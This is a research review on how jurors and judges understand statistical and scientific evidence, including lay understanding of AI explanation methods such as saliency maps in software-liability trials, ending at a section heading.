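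In 1901 Learned Hand, later a celebrated judge, asked how a jury could choose between two experts when it needs experts only because it lacks their knowledge. Valerie Hans, a law professor at Cornell University, quotes the question in *Juries Judging Science* (2025), a review of the research. She concludes that juries mostly do a good job but have particular trouble with statistics and research methods.

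### From a match to a probability of guilt

Suppose the other evidence makes a suspect 20 per cent likely to be guilty, and a laboratory then finds that the suspect shares the culprit's blood type, which 10 per cent of the population has. The match raises the probability of guilt to about 71 per cent. It is a mistake to conclude that the probability is 90 per cent because an innocent person would have only a 10 per cent chance of matching. *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987) recounts a conversation in which an experienced prosecutor made this mistake.

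To see the mistake, imagine 100 such suspects, 20 of them guilty and 80 innocent. All 20 guilty suspects match, and so do 8 of the innocent ones. Of the 28 who match, 20 are guilty, which is 71 per cent. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{innocent}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{guilty})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{innocent})}$$

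The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the match points to guilt. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. The odds of guilt before the match were 20 to 80, or 0.25, so the odds after it are 2.5, which is again a probability of 71 per cent. If the other evidence had made guilt only 1 per cent likely, the same match would raise the probability to about 9 per cent.

Thompson and Schumann called the prosecutor's error the prosecutor's fallacy. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) points out that defence lawyers have also used it to argue for a client's innocence. The defence attorney's fallacy is the opposite error of dismissing a match as worthless because many other people would also match. If 1 per cent of a city of a million people have the blood type, 10,000 residents share it, but few of them would be suspects for any other reason.

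Jurors could make the prosecutor's mistake about software. In the earlier example of planted faults, a method that was right four times out of five was probably wrong when it identified the radar as the cause, because the radar rarely fails. A juror who ignored this might conclude that the radar was 80 per cent likely to have failed.

Thompson and Schumann gave 144 undergraduates a written summary of a liquor-store robbery. The students first estimated the suspect's guilt from the basic facts. They then read that the suspect's hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the robber's ski mask, and that 2 per cent of people have such hair. Half the students received this figure as a probability and half as a number of people.

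| How the expert presented the 2 per cent | Prosecutor's fallacy | Defence attorney's fallacy | Average final estimate of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2 per cent chance of matching if innocent | 22.2% | 8.3% | 72% |
| 2 per cent of people, or 20,000 in a city of a million | 4.2% | 16.7% | 53% |

The two descriptions are equivalent, but the first produced five times as many cases of the prosecutor's fallacy. The difference in cases of the defence attorney's fallacy was small enough to be due to chance. Most students committed neither fallacy and gave the match too little weight. Their average final estimate was 63 per cent, but the formula gave 93 per cent when applied to their own starting estimates.

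In a second experiment, 73 students read an argument for each fallacy, and only 16 recognised that both were wrong. Fifty accepted the defence's argument and 21 the prosecution's. The evidence should have raised a detective's estimate of guilt from 10 to 92 per cent, but the students' average answer was 28 per cent.

These were students reading a few pages on their own. Hans, Kaye and colleagues came closer to a trial in *Science in the jury box* (2011), showing 480 members of a jury pool a one-hour video of a robbery trial in which two experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA from hairs in a sweatshirt. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, so maternal relatives share it, and a match is less distinctive than with ordinary DNA. Comprehension was moderately good, though some jurors made errors. Jurors with more education understood more, while those who worried about the dangers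 of science understood less.

A companion article with the same main title, *Science in the Jury Box*, looks at how these jurors treated the prosecution's most impressive number, the 99.98 per cent of people the test would exclude. That would still leave about 200 possible sources in a city of a million. Some jurors committed the classic fallacies, but the figure did not overwhelm the group as a whole. Errors that favoured the defence were more common than errors that favoured the prosecution, so jurors in these experiments more often gave the statistics too little weight than too much, although lawyers who oppose statistical evidence often argue that numbers will dazzle jurors.

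### Strong evidence undervalued, weak evidence reversed

Many forensic scientists now favour giving courts the likelihood ratio itself. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers on how lay people understand it. A ratio of one million should lead people to multiply the odds they assign by a million, but in these experiments they often multiplied them by less than ten. No way of presenting the ratio reliably corrected this underweighting.

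Participants generally gave more weight to larger ratios, but in one experiment, ratios of 5 and 55 had about the same effect as each other, as did ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people sort the numbers into low and high, with a boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. Most of the studies compared only two values, so they could not have detected this.

When an expert says that a finding gives "weak or limited" support to the prosecution, some people become less inclined to believe the prosecution, even though any support should make them more inclined. In a 2014 experiment by Kristy Martire and colleagues, 64 per cent of participants who received only a verbal description of the evidence's strength reacted this way, compared with 13 per cent of those who received a number. One plausible reason is that people expect each side to present its best evidence,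 so they take a weak finding to mean that nothing better exists. Martire has reported that small changes in an expert's wording greatly changed mock jurors' reactions, according to the National Association of Science Writers' *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*.

This effect would penalise experts for the candour that judges are supposed to encourage. Suppose a plaintiff's expert testifies that a saliency map gives limited support to the theory that glare caused the car's error, but that the replay is much stronger evidence. Some jurors may count the map against the theory, so the expert would do better to leave it out.

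Estimates of how common the prosecutor's fallacy is depend heavily on the task. When participants stated their own probabilities, 2 to 17 per cent gave answers that matched the fallacy. When researchers showed participants a sentence containing the fallacy and asked whether it was correct, as many as 93 per cent failed to object. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many of them agreed because the sentence resembled the testimony they had just read. The higher figures may therefore reflect careless reading more than how jurors reason, although a lawyer's closing argument can also resemble the testimony while changing its meaning.

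Prior beliefs about a technique also affect how much weight people give the numbers. In *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) presented DNA and shoe print evidence with the same ratios. When participants gave their answers as odds, a ratio of a million had more effect than a ratio of 100 for DNA, but not for shoe prints. This may be sensible, since people have reason to doubt that a shoe print could be so decisive.

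Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) ran an online experiment with 897 people for *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*. The odds of a guilty decision were about seven times as high when the expert had compared fingerprints as when the expert had compared voices. Information about error rates reduced guilty votes most clearly for fingerprints, which participants had trusted more.

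When jurors hear evidence from an unfamiliar method, such as an experiment on a network's internal activations, the method's track record may be the most useful figure to give them. *Diagnostic Information versus Likelihood Ratios* (2022) compared telling people how well examiners perform, including how often they err, with giving them a likelihood ratio. People made better-calibrated judgements when they had the performance figures. Few methods for explaining a model's errors have such figures.

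### Flaws in an expert's research

An expert's statistics are only as good as the study that produced them. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) tested whether 248 people eligible for jury service could recognise three common flaws in a psychologist's research. Participants read about a civil case in which an expert described a study. Some read about a sound study, and others about a version with one flaw. An expert who tests why a model failed can make the same mistakes:

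- Missing control group: the expert erases a reflection from the crash frame and the car brakes. Unless the expert also erases an equally large patch elsewhere, the jury cannot tell whether the reflection mattered or whether any edit would have done the same.
- Confound: the editing program also brightens the frame, so either change could have triggered the brakes.
- Experimenter bias: the engineer who decides what a network's features represent knows which label would help the client.

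Participants rated the evidence lower than the sound version when the control group was missing, but not when the evidence had the confound or the bias. None of the flaws changed their verdicts. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) repeated the comparison with 223 people and a child sexual abuse case, and again only the missing control group lowered the ratings.

This result fits Americans' general knowledge of science. In a national survey that Hans cites, 60 per cent of adults could identify the value of a control group. A confound is harder to notice because the study looks complete, and the listener has to think of an alternative explanation that nobody has mentioned.

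The newest experiment tested how people respond to signs of a study's quality instead of its flaws. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave people with and without doctorates short criminal cases in which the defence relied on a study of false memories. Among those without doctorates, average confidence in a finding was 68 out of 100 when the study had about 1,000 participants and 53 when it had about 10. Unlike people with doctorates, they had no more confidence in replications or in meta-analyses, which combine many studies, than in single new studies.

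None of these signs of quality changed either group's judgements of guilt, which stayed near the middle of the scale. This agrees with the 2009 experiment, in which people could notice a problem without changing their verdict. The result is weaker evidence against jurors than it seems, because even an excellent study of how suggestive questions distort memory is little help in deciding whether one particular witness was wrong. A replay of the crash with the car's own software concerns the disputed event directly, so its quality might matter more to a verdict.

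### Content or credentials

Jurors who cannot evaluate an expert's argument can still judge the expert. Psychologists distinguish between central processing, in which people think about a message's content, and peripheral processing, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's qualifications. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested when mock jurors do each by showing them a video of a trial in which scientists testified about whether PCBs, the chemicals at issue in *Joiner*, had caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied the complexity of an expert's testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials.

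Better credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, participants relied mainly on what the expert said. This matters for software cases because an accurate account of an activation-patching experiment is complicated. If two experts give equally difficult explanations, jurors might find the one from the more famous university more persuasive.

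Interviews with real jurors are more encouraging. Ivkovic and Hans (2003) analysed interviews with 55 jurors from seven civil trials and found that they considered experts' qualifications and motives, but also whether the testimony was clear, complete and consistent with other evidence. However, jurors may not know or admit what influenced them, so interviews cannot rule out the effect that Cooper and colleagues found.

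Arizona lets jurors submit questions to witnesses, which gives a record of what they wanted to know during the trial. Hans recounts a study by Shari Diamond and colleagues of 50 civil trials there. Jurors put 257 questions to experts, of which a third concerned causation and only 5.8 per cent concerned credentials or experience. Diamond took this as a sign of central processing, meaning that jurors weighed the content of the testimony rather than relying on cues such as credentials. But lawyers go through an expert's qualifications at the start of testimony, so jurors may have had few questions left about them. Recordings of the same juries' deliberations are stronger evidence, because they show that jurors discussed credentials but also tried to work out whether the experts were right.

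### Opposing experts and cross-examination

The Supreme Court in *Daubert* trusted cross-examination and contrary evidence to expose weak testimony. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether contrary evidence does this, using a written trial transcript in which the defence's expert described either high-quality or low-quality research. The transcript included either no opposing expert, one who gave standard testimony, or one who criticised the first expert's methods.

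The opposing expert made participants more sceptical of all expert testimony but did not help them tell good research from bad. Because the first expert had testified for the defence, participants who read the opposing expert's testimony also convicted more often. A similar reaction in a civil case about software would usually help the carmaker, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof and loses if the jury disregards both experts.

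Other experiments suggest that the content of the rebuttal matters. Mitchell and Garrett (2021) had a defence expert answer a prosecution fingerprint examiner. The rebuttal neutralised the prosecution's evidence when the defence expert said the print was too poor to judge or excluded the defendant. A rebuttal about methods and error rates was less effective. But in a later experiment, an expert who described the research on the limits of firearms examination did reduce the impact of the prosecution examiner's testimony. An expert who reruns the crash frame and gets a different answer may therefore persuade jurors more easily than one who explains why saliency maps are unreliable, even if the second expert has the better argument.

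Cross-examination has a mixed record of helping jurors spot flawed science. Margaret Bull Kovera, who ran many of these experiments, reviews them in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors see the problem with a missing control group, but not with an unreliable psychological test or a study that failed to measure what it was supposed to. Saliency maps often have this last problem, because experts offer them as evidence of a cause when they measure something else.

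### What deliberation adds

Most mock jurors decide alone, although real jurors must deliberate. Hans and colleagues tested their 480 jurors' understanding of the DNA evidence before and after deliberation. Jurors with less formal education understood less beforehand and improved the most. Diamond saw a similar process in the Arizona recordings, where jurors who understood the evidence better helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

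*Individual versus group decision making* reports a mock trial in which one side's expert had strong research and the other's had weak research, so one verdict was scientifically accurate. Jurors deciding alone more often reached that verdict when cross-examination exposed flaws in the research. In groups, jurors who favoured the accurate verdict were more persuasive when they talked about the experts, such as their credentials, than when they talked about the research. Such arguments could presumably support an inaccurate verdict just as well. An engineer on the jury might explain an attribution graph correctly to the other jurors, or might confidently persuade them of a mistake.

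### Are judges any better?

*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) reports a survey of 400 US state judges about the *Daubert* factors. Judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, and most understood peer review and general acceptance. But only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove, and about as few clearly understood error rates. A judge who doesn't understand error rates would be unlikely to notice if an expert quoted the software's error rate instead of the explanation method's.

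Kovera and McAuliff (2000) asked Florida judges whether they would admit a psychologist's study in a sexual-harassment case. Some judges read about a sound version of the study, and others read about a version with a flaw, such as a missing control group or a confound. The study's quality did not affect their decisions. The judges worked from a written description, without the briefs and hearings that would normally alert them to problems, but lawyers might not have helped. When Kovera and colleagues gave lawyers the same materials, the lawyers seldom planned to cross-examine the expert about these flaws, and they questioned the sound study as often as the flawed ones.

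In the same study, 95 per cent of the lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude the expert, and the quality of the research made no difference to their answers. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* quotes a 2019 article by Chorn and Kovera, who conclude from this pattern that such motions are unlikely to help judges screen expert evidence either.

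In these studies judges missed much the same flaws as jurors, so replacing the jury with a judge would not by itself solve the problem. Judges have more experience and time than jurors, and can ask for a written explanation or a second hearing. But Hans cites a finding that only about 7 per cent of US federal judges majored in science or technology at college.

### How much the experiments say about real trials

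The main defence of juries comes from real verdicts. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided the jury trials they presided over. Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of both criminal and civil trials. Neil Vidmar and Valerie Hans used such findings to defend juries in *American Juries* (2007). Later studies also found substantial agreement, and disagreement was no more common in complex cases than in simple ones. If jurors often failed to follow complex evidence, one would expect them to disagree with judges more often in complex cases.

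This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Some agreement would occur by chance. If judges and juries each convicted 70 per cent of defendants at random, they would agree 58 per cent of the time. Judges and jurors might also make the same mistakes. If both trusted the expert with the better credentials whenever the testimony became difficult, they would agree just as often.

Case studies can evaluate juries without using the judge as the standard. The sociologist Richard Lempert examined 13 complex jury trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely, and rated 11 of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible. In one trade secrets trial, the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, but their views of the case were still mostly sensible because they could decide it fairly without a chemist's understanding. Jurors in the Florida Tesla case were in a similar position because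 the plaintiffs did not have to prove why the software failed.

Mock-juror studies let researchers control exactly what participants see, so they can tell what caused a difference, but the setting is artificial. Nearly all the studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed presented the evidence in writing, and some odd answers in online experiments may come from inattentive participants. Several studies described a ratio about whether two samples came from the same person and then asked about guilt, but a participant could understand the ratio and still think the suspect had an innocent reason for being there.

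Wiechert and colleagues acknowledge that their participants did not deliberate, heard no arguments from lawyers and faced no consequences for a wrong decision. The lack of consequences may matter a good deal. Mock jurors in *Juror Characteristics and Decision Making in a Developed Coercive Control Case* overwhelmingly voted guilty, and one suggested reason is that nobody would go to prison.

Using students as mock jurors affects verdicts less than critics often assume. *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors' Note Taking* cites research that found no difference between the verdicts of students and other people. But Hans and colleagues found that education improves understanding, so experiments on students may underestimate how often ordinary jurors make mistakes. Mock jurors probably do worse than real juries because they don't deliberate, but their short, simple materials probably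 make the task easier than a trial about software, which could include days of conflicting testimony. Researchers do not know which effect is larger.

### What the research implies for evidence about causes

Most of the experiments on statistics involve evidence about who left a trace, whereas jurors in a software case must decide why something happened. The findings on research flaws are therefore more relevant, because a study needs a control group and an absence of confounds to show causation. Jurors seem fairly well equipped to ask "compared with what?", and a counterfactual replay supplies that comparison. But they are likely to miss that an edit changed two things at once, or that a partisan expert chose the baseline from twenty candidates.

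Participants in Cooper and colleagues' experiment had to decide whether a chemical had made someone ill, which is directly a question of causation. The experiment suggests that a simple causal experiment would be safer to present to a jury than a complicated explanation of the same error. If jurors can understand that the car braked once the reflection was gone, they have less need to rely on the expert's reputation.

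Jurors may also let blame influence their view of cause. In an experiment by Mark Alicke (1992), a driver had an accident while speeding home to hide either an anniversary present for his parents or some cocaine. Participants held the driver with the cocaine more responsible for the accident, in otherwise identical circumstances. In a trial over driver-assistance software, evidence that a carmaker exaggerated what its product could do is relevant to whether it misled drivers. It does not show that better software would have stopped the car in time, but jurors angered by the exaggeration may be more willing to believe that it would have.

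Even a jury that understands each witness can generalise wrongly about causes. In an asbestos trial that Lempert studied, an expert for several plaintiffs testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, so the jury compensated every plaintiff as if each would become as ill as the worst affected. In a case about several crashes involving a machine learning system, a jury that heard a convincing account of one crash could similarly assume that the same fault explained the others.

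Different juries can also reach different conclusions from similar science. In lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, experts have disagreed about whether it causes non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a type of cancer, and some juries have found for the plaintiff and others for the manufacturer. After one jury decided that Roundup had more likely than not caused Edwin Hardeman's cancer, the trial judge wrote that "the metaphorical jury is still out" on whether it causes the disease in general. Each jury also had to consider a different plaintiff's exposure and medical history, so conflicting verdicts don't necessarily mean that any jury misunderstood the evidence.

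## Do explanations help lay people judge a model's errors?

Researchers have also tested how people without technical training use explanations of AI, but most of these experiments gave participants a different task from a juror's. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, participants read a claim, an AI system's verdict on it, and an explanation that highlights parts of the evidence, then decide whether they can rely on the verdict. Jurors in the Florida case already knew that the car should not have hit the Tahoe. In a case that depends on the cause of an error, jurors would have to decide why the error happened.

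An explanation that makes people trust a wrong answer therefore does less damage in a trial where everyone knows the answer was wrong. It matters more whether people can use an explanation to work out what the model would have done in other circumstances, and whether they notice when they have misunderstood the explanation.

### Seeing how the model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 lay people in total estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that used either two or eight features of an apartment. Some participants could see the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so differences in behaviour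 came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box, even though on ordinary apartments they would have done better, on average, by copying the model's predictions.

One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because its formula did not account for that unusual combination. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. On another unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants who had the model's help made worse estimates than those who had no model, and seeing the formula made their estimates even worse. The team found the same pattern when it repeated the experiment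 with typical U.S. prices.

Information overload is the most likely reason. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who were then shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than before. In the fourth, participants saw a note that certain apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

A trial about a known error works like that note, because it draws attention to the occasion when the model failed. In such a trial, seeing a simple formula probably wouldn't hurt jurors' judgment, and it could help them work out what the model would have done with other inputs. The danger is greater when the parties dispute whether the output was a mistake, as they might over a chatbot's medical advice. But few systems that end up in court have a formula with only two features, and participants who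 saw a formula with all eight features were the worst at predicting the model's output and the least accurate at estimating prices.

### Heat maps and wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested visual explanations on 950 people recruited online, who on average rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. Some saw photographs of birds with a heat map from Grad-CAM, one of the saliency methods that passed the randomization test. The researchers left out the species names so that participants had to rely on the map. Those participants judged 72.4 per cent of the model's correct predictions to be correct, but also 67.2 per cent of its wrong ones. With three other kinds of explanation, participants accepted between 54 and 63 per cent of the wrong predictions.

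Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They may be right, but no group judged the predictions without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the misplaced belief came from the heat maps. Even without heat maps, people may assume that a model is usually right.

Another task, which came closer to a dispute between experts, showed participants four possible answers for one photograph, each with its own heat map, and asked them to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time when the model was right and 26.4 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would have given 25 per cent.

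The researchers also asked which answer the model had chosen. When the model was wrong, participants identified its answer 53.6 per cent of the time, about twice the rate of guessing, so the maps gave them some information about the model but none about which answer was true.

If two experts showed a jury different maps of the crash frame, jurors might prefer the one that highlighted what a careful driver would have looked at. That would be a sensible way to guess how a model reached a correct answer, but a poor way to guess why it failed.

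*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. This criticism mostly concerns methods that compare an image with stored examples, and it weakens the heat map results less. Kim and colleagues point out that each of their studies had only 50 participants and was far from real use.

Participants valued the explanations despite their poor performance. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 per cent more accurate before they would switch to it for a low-risk use, such as naming birds, and 10.9 per cent more accurate for a high-risk one, such as autonomous driving.

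### Finding a cue the model should not use

Defenders of saliency maps recommend them for finding shortcuts, such as a hospital watermark that a disease classifier might rely on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can use the maps this way. They trained some models on images with a planted cue, such as a text tag or a blurred background, and confirmed that adding the cue to a new image usually changed the model's answer.

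They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a model themselves, so the group knew more than a typical jury. Only some participants received a warning about possible cues. The table gives the median rating of the flawed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
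| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, none of the three explanations led participants to reject the flawed model, though all three made them more doubtful. With a warning, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. Concept scores measure how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept the user chose in advance, such as "striped pattern". The ratings are fairly coarse. Warned participants who saw no explanation rated the flawed model 4 and a sound one 3, so a difference of one point may mean little.

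Jurors would resemble the warned group, because the plaintiff's expert would tell them which cue to suspect. But Adebayo and colleagues found, in a test without human participants, that maps highlighted the tag on hand X-rays both for a model that relied on it and for a model that ignored it. With plain gradients, the similarity to a map highlighting only the tag was 0.65 for the first model and 0.56 for the second, where 1 means identical. A juror who saw the tag highlighted could therefore hardly tell whether the model relied on it. Erasing the tag and running the model again would show whether it did.

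### The illusion of understanding

People often think they understand how a device works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, after finding that people rated their understanding of things like crossbows lower once they had tried to explain them. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people using Shapley values.

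Their participants imagined lending money through an online platform. A table showed 16 loan requests with a model's prediction of the risk of default, and coloured shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. In the larger of two studies, 107 people with university degrees rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points:

1. After seeing only the predictions, they gave an average rating of 4.33.
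2. After exploring the explanations, they gave 4.75.
3. After learning how they had done on an eight-question test about what the model would predict, they gave 3.64.

Participants answered 2.66 questions correctly on average, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. The explanations may have taught them something, but much less than they had thought, and they ended up less confident than before they saw any explanation.

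Jurors never see a test score, but deliberation might partly replace it, since jurors have to explain their views to one another. In the smaller study, a moderator supervised 40 people, and 48 per cent lowered their rating after writing out how the model worked. Only 25 per cent of the unsupervised participants did so, their average rating hardly moved, and they spent much less time on the tasks. A juror who has to defend an account of the model to eleven others may therefore find gaps in that account, but private reflection probably won't be enough.

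*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports a finding that AI novices gain less from explanations than experts do but are more likely to be satisfied with them without good reason.

Explanations in plain language have the same problem. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes an experiment with a system that answers questions about photographs and explains its answers. The researchers sometimes removed the colour from the photographs before the system processed them, which limited what it could do. The explanations did not help participants notice this limitation, and generally made the system seem more competent.

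People also mistake an explanation of one output for an account of the whole model. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes this as a common way to form beliefs that an explanation does not support. Its participants studied explanations of single predictions and tried to extract several pieces of information, some of which the explanations could not provide. The project offers conversational guidance to correct such misreadings. An expert witness could also correct them by telling jurors what a saliency map does not show, though the party that hired the expert has little reason to encourage this.

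### Counterfactual and causal explanations

Counterfactual explanations have produced some of the more encouraging results. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the decisions of an app that estimates whether someone has drunk too much to drive. The app used five facts, including weight, units of alcohol and whether the person had eaten. After each of 40 practice cases, a participant received one of three messages:

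- a counterfactual explanation, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit;
- a causal explanation, which said that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units;
- a plain statement that John was over the limit.

Participants then judged 40 new cases without messages. Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6 per cent of the time, the causal group 61.4 per cent and the group with plain statements 59.0 per cent. Only the difference between the counterfactual and plain-statement groups was statistically significant, and it amounts to about two extra correct answers in 40 cases.

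The counterfactual group also trusted the app more than the causal group, with an average score of 26.2 against 20.2, but was not significantly more accurate. Jurors may therefore be more convinced by an expert who says that the car would have braked with a better camera reading than by one who says that it failed to brake because the reading was poor, even if they learn about as much from either.

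Participants did better with facts that had two possible values, such as a full or empty stomach, than with quantities such as weight. Jurors may likewise find it easier to reason about whether a reflection was on the road than about a camera reading of 0.4 or 0.5.

Participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found counterfactual explanations harder to understand, and less complete, than a list of how much each feature mattered. They also tended to find an explanation easy when they had understood what it stated but misread what it left out. If jurors behave the same way, their feeling that an expert was clear would be a poor guide to whether they would draw the right conclusions.

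An explanation seems to help most when it makes the model's answer easy to check. In five studies published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI system's help. On hard mazes, explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but explanations that were hard to follow helped less. A juror could easily follow a video of the car braking once an engineer has erased the reflection, but would have nothing to check in a list of Shapley values.

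### Experts and pooled results

Data scientists can over-trust these tools too. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 practitioners using two popular tools, one of them SHAP, and surveyed 197 more. Many relied on the charts but could not correctly describe what they showed. According to Chromik and colleagues, the practitioners took the explanations at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model. Having an engineer on the jury would therefore not necessarily prevent a chart from misleading it.

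Reviews of the wider research report mixed results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations given as rules or examples often made non-experts rely more on a model's predictions, including wrong ones. It also describes a study in which 17 non-experts understood a recommendation system better after learning about its whole process.

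In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They found no clear sign that explanations changed this. The experiments measured decisions made with a model's help, so they are weaker evidence about whether explanations help people diagnose its errors.

### Does the picture itself persuade?

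A saliency map might influence jurors just by looking scientific. Psychologists have studied a similar worry about brain scans since *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007). In the first of its three experiments, 156 students read short invented articles, including one concluding that watching television improves mathematical ability because both use the same part of the brain. Students rated the reasoning in an article more highly when it came with a brain scan than when it came with a bar graph or no picture.

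The second experiment compared the scan with a colourful map of brain activity that did not look like a brain. Articles with the scan were again rated higher, although the difference would not be significant in a standard two-sided test. In the third, students who saw a scan agreed more with a news article's conclusion that scanning could detect lies. McCabe and Castel described the effects as small to medium.

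Later researchers mostly failed to replicate the effect, according to a review by Aono, Yaffe and Kober (2019), *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*. One team compared a scan with an artist's picture of a head, a film still and no picture, and found no differences. Another found that scans did no better than stock photographs or bar charts. Robert Michael and colleagues then ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, combined the results with the original data and concluded that a brain image had little or no influence.

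*Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (BPS Research Digest, 2013) reports that readers' age and education made no difference to the results of these replications. One suggested reason is that a scan means no more than an ink blot to somebody who does not know how scanning works. Another is that the public has become more sceptical of neuroscience since the original study.

The effect of technical language on lay people's judgments has replicated better than the effect of pictures. In an experiment that Aono and colleagues describe, people without training in neuroscience found bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when the explanations included irrelevant information about the brain. Michael and colleagues replicated this result.

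In 2011, Nicholas Schweitzer and colleagues reported four experiments in which about 1,500 people eligible for jury service read summaries of criminal cases. In each case, an expert testified that the defendant had a mental disorder. Adding brain images to neuroscientific testimony made no detectable difference to participants' judgements. In a later eye-tracking experiment, reported in *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias*, lay people looked at a scan differently from a bar graph but did not judge the defendant differently. Aono and colleagues conclude that images have no special persuasive power, though neuroscientific evidence as a whole can make mock jurors more lenient in some decisions, such as those about the death penalty. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* describes the results on jurors as divided.

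These studies suggest that a colourful map would add little to an expert's testimony merely by being a picture. A judge who worries about misleading the jury should probably examine what the expert says about the map at least as closely as the map itself.

But research on brain scans is an imperfect guide to the effects of saliency maps. In McCabe and Castel's experiments, the scan repeated what the text had already explained, and few readers could have interpreted it without the text. With a saliency map, anybody can see that a red patch lies over the road markings and not over the Tahoe. Jurors may therefore draw their own conclusions from the map, as participants in the bird experiment readily did from heat maps. The risk then comes from what jurors think the map means, which the research on brain images was not designed to measure.

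### Whom mock jurors blame

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how mock jurors divide fault when an AI system causes harm. The 199 participants, Americans recruited online, each judged two of four invented cases, which included a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's data. After brief training on negligence, including the but-for test, they divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself.

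Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. The law does not recognise an AI system as a person that can be at fault, so the researchers then told everyone to divide the fault again among only the victim, the company and the user. One participant had first given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. The second time, this participant gave 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, a victim with losses of $100,000 would recover at most $75,000 instead of $90,000.

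How often this happened depends on who should absorb the system's share of the fault. If the company should absorb all of it, some went elsewhere in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the system (73 per cent). If everyone's share should rise in proportion, the victim or the user received more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 judgements (27 per cent). Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. The lower figure is safer to use, because the higher one is right only if the company should absorb the system's whole share, which is legally disputed.

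Verdict forms don't list the AI system as a party, so real jurors may make this adjustment without anyone noticing. However, the participants did not deliberate and read only a paragraph about each case. Those who attributed more mental abilities to the AI systems they used every day blamed the system in the experiment only slightly more, and the difference could be due to chance.

Earlier research on cars is inconsistent. Nguyen and colleagues cite one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. An expert's explanation might affect blame. If the expert says the software "ignored" the Tahoe, for example, jurors might think of the software as a culprit separate from the company that designed it. The 2026 experiment can't show whether this happens, because it varied the compensation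 rules and not the explanation of the AI system's error. Learning how their percentages would affect the payment seldom led participants to change them enough to alter who paid.

### Choosing between two experts

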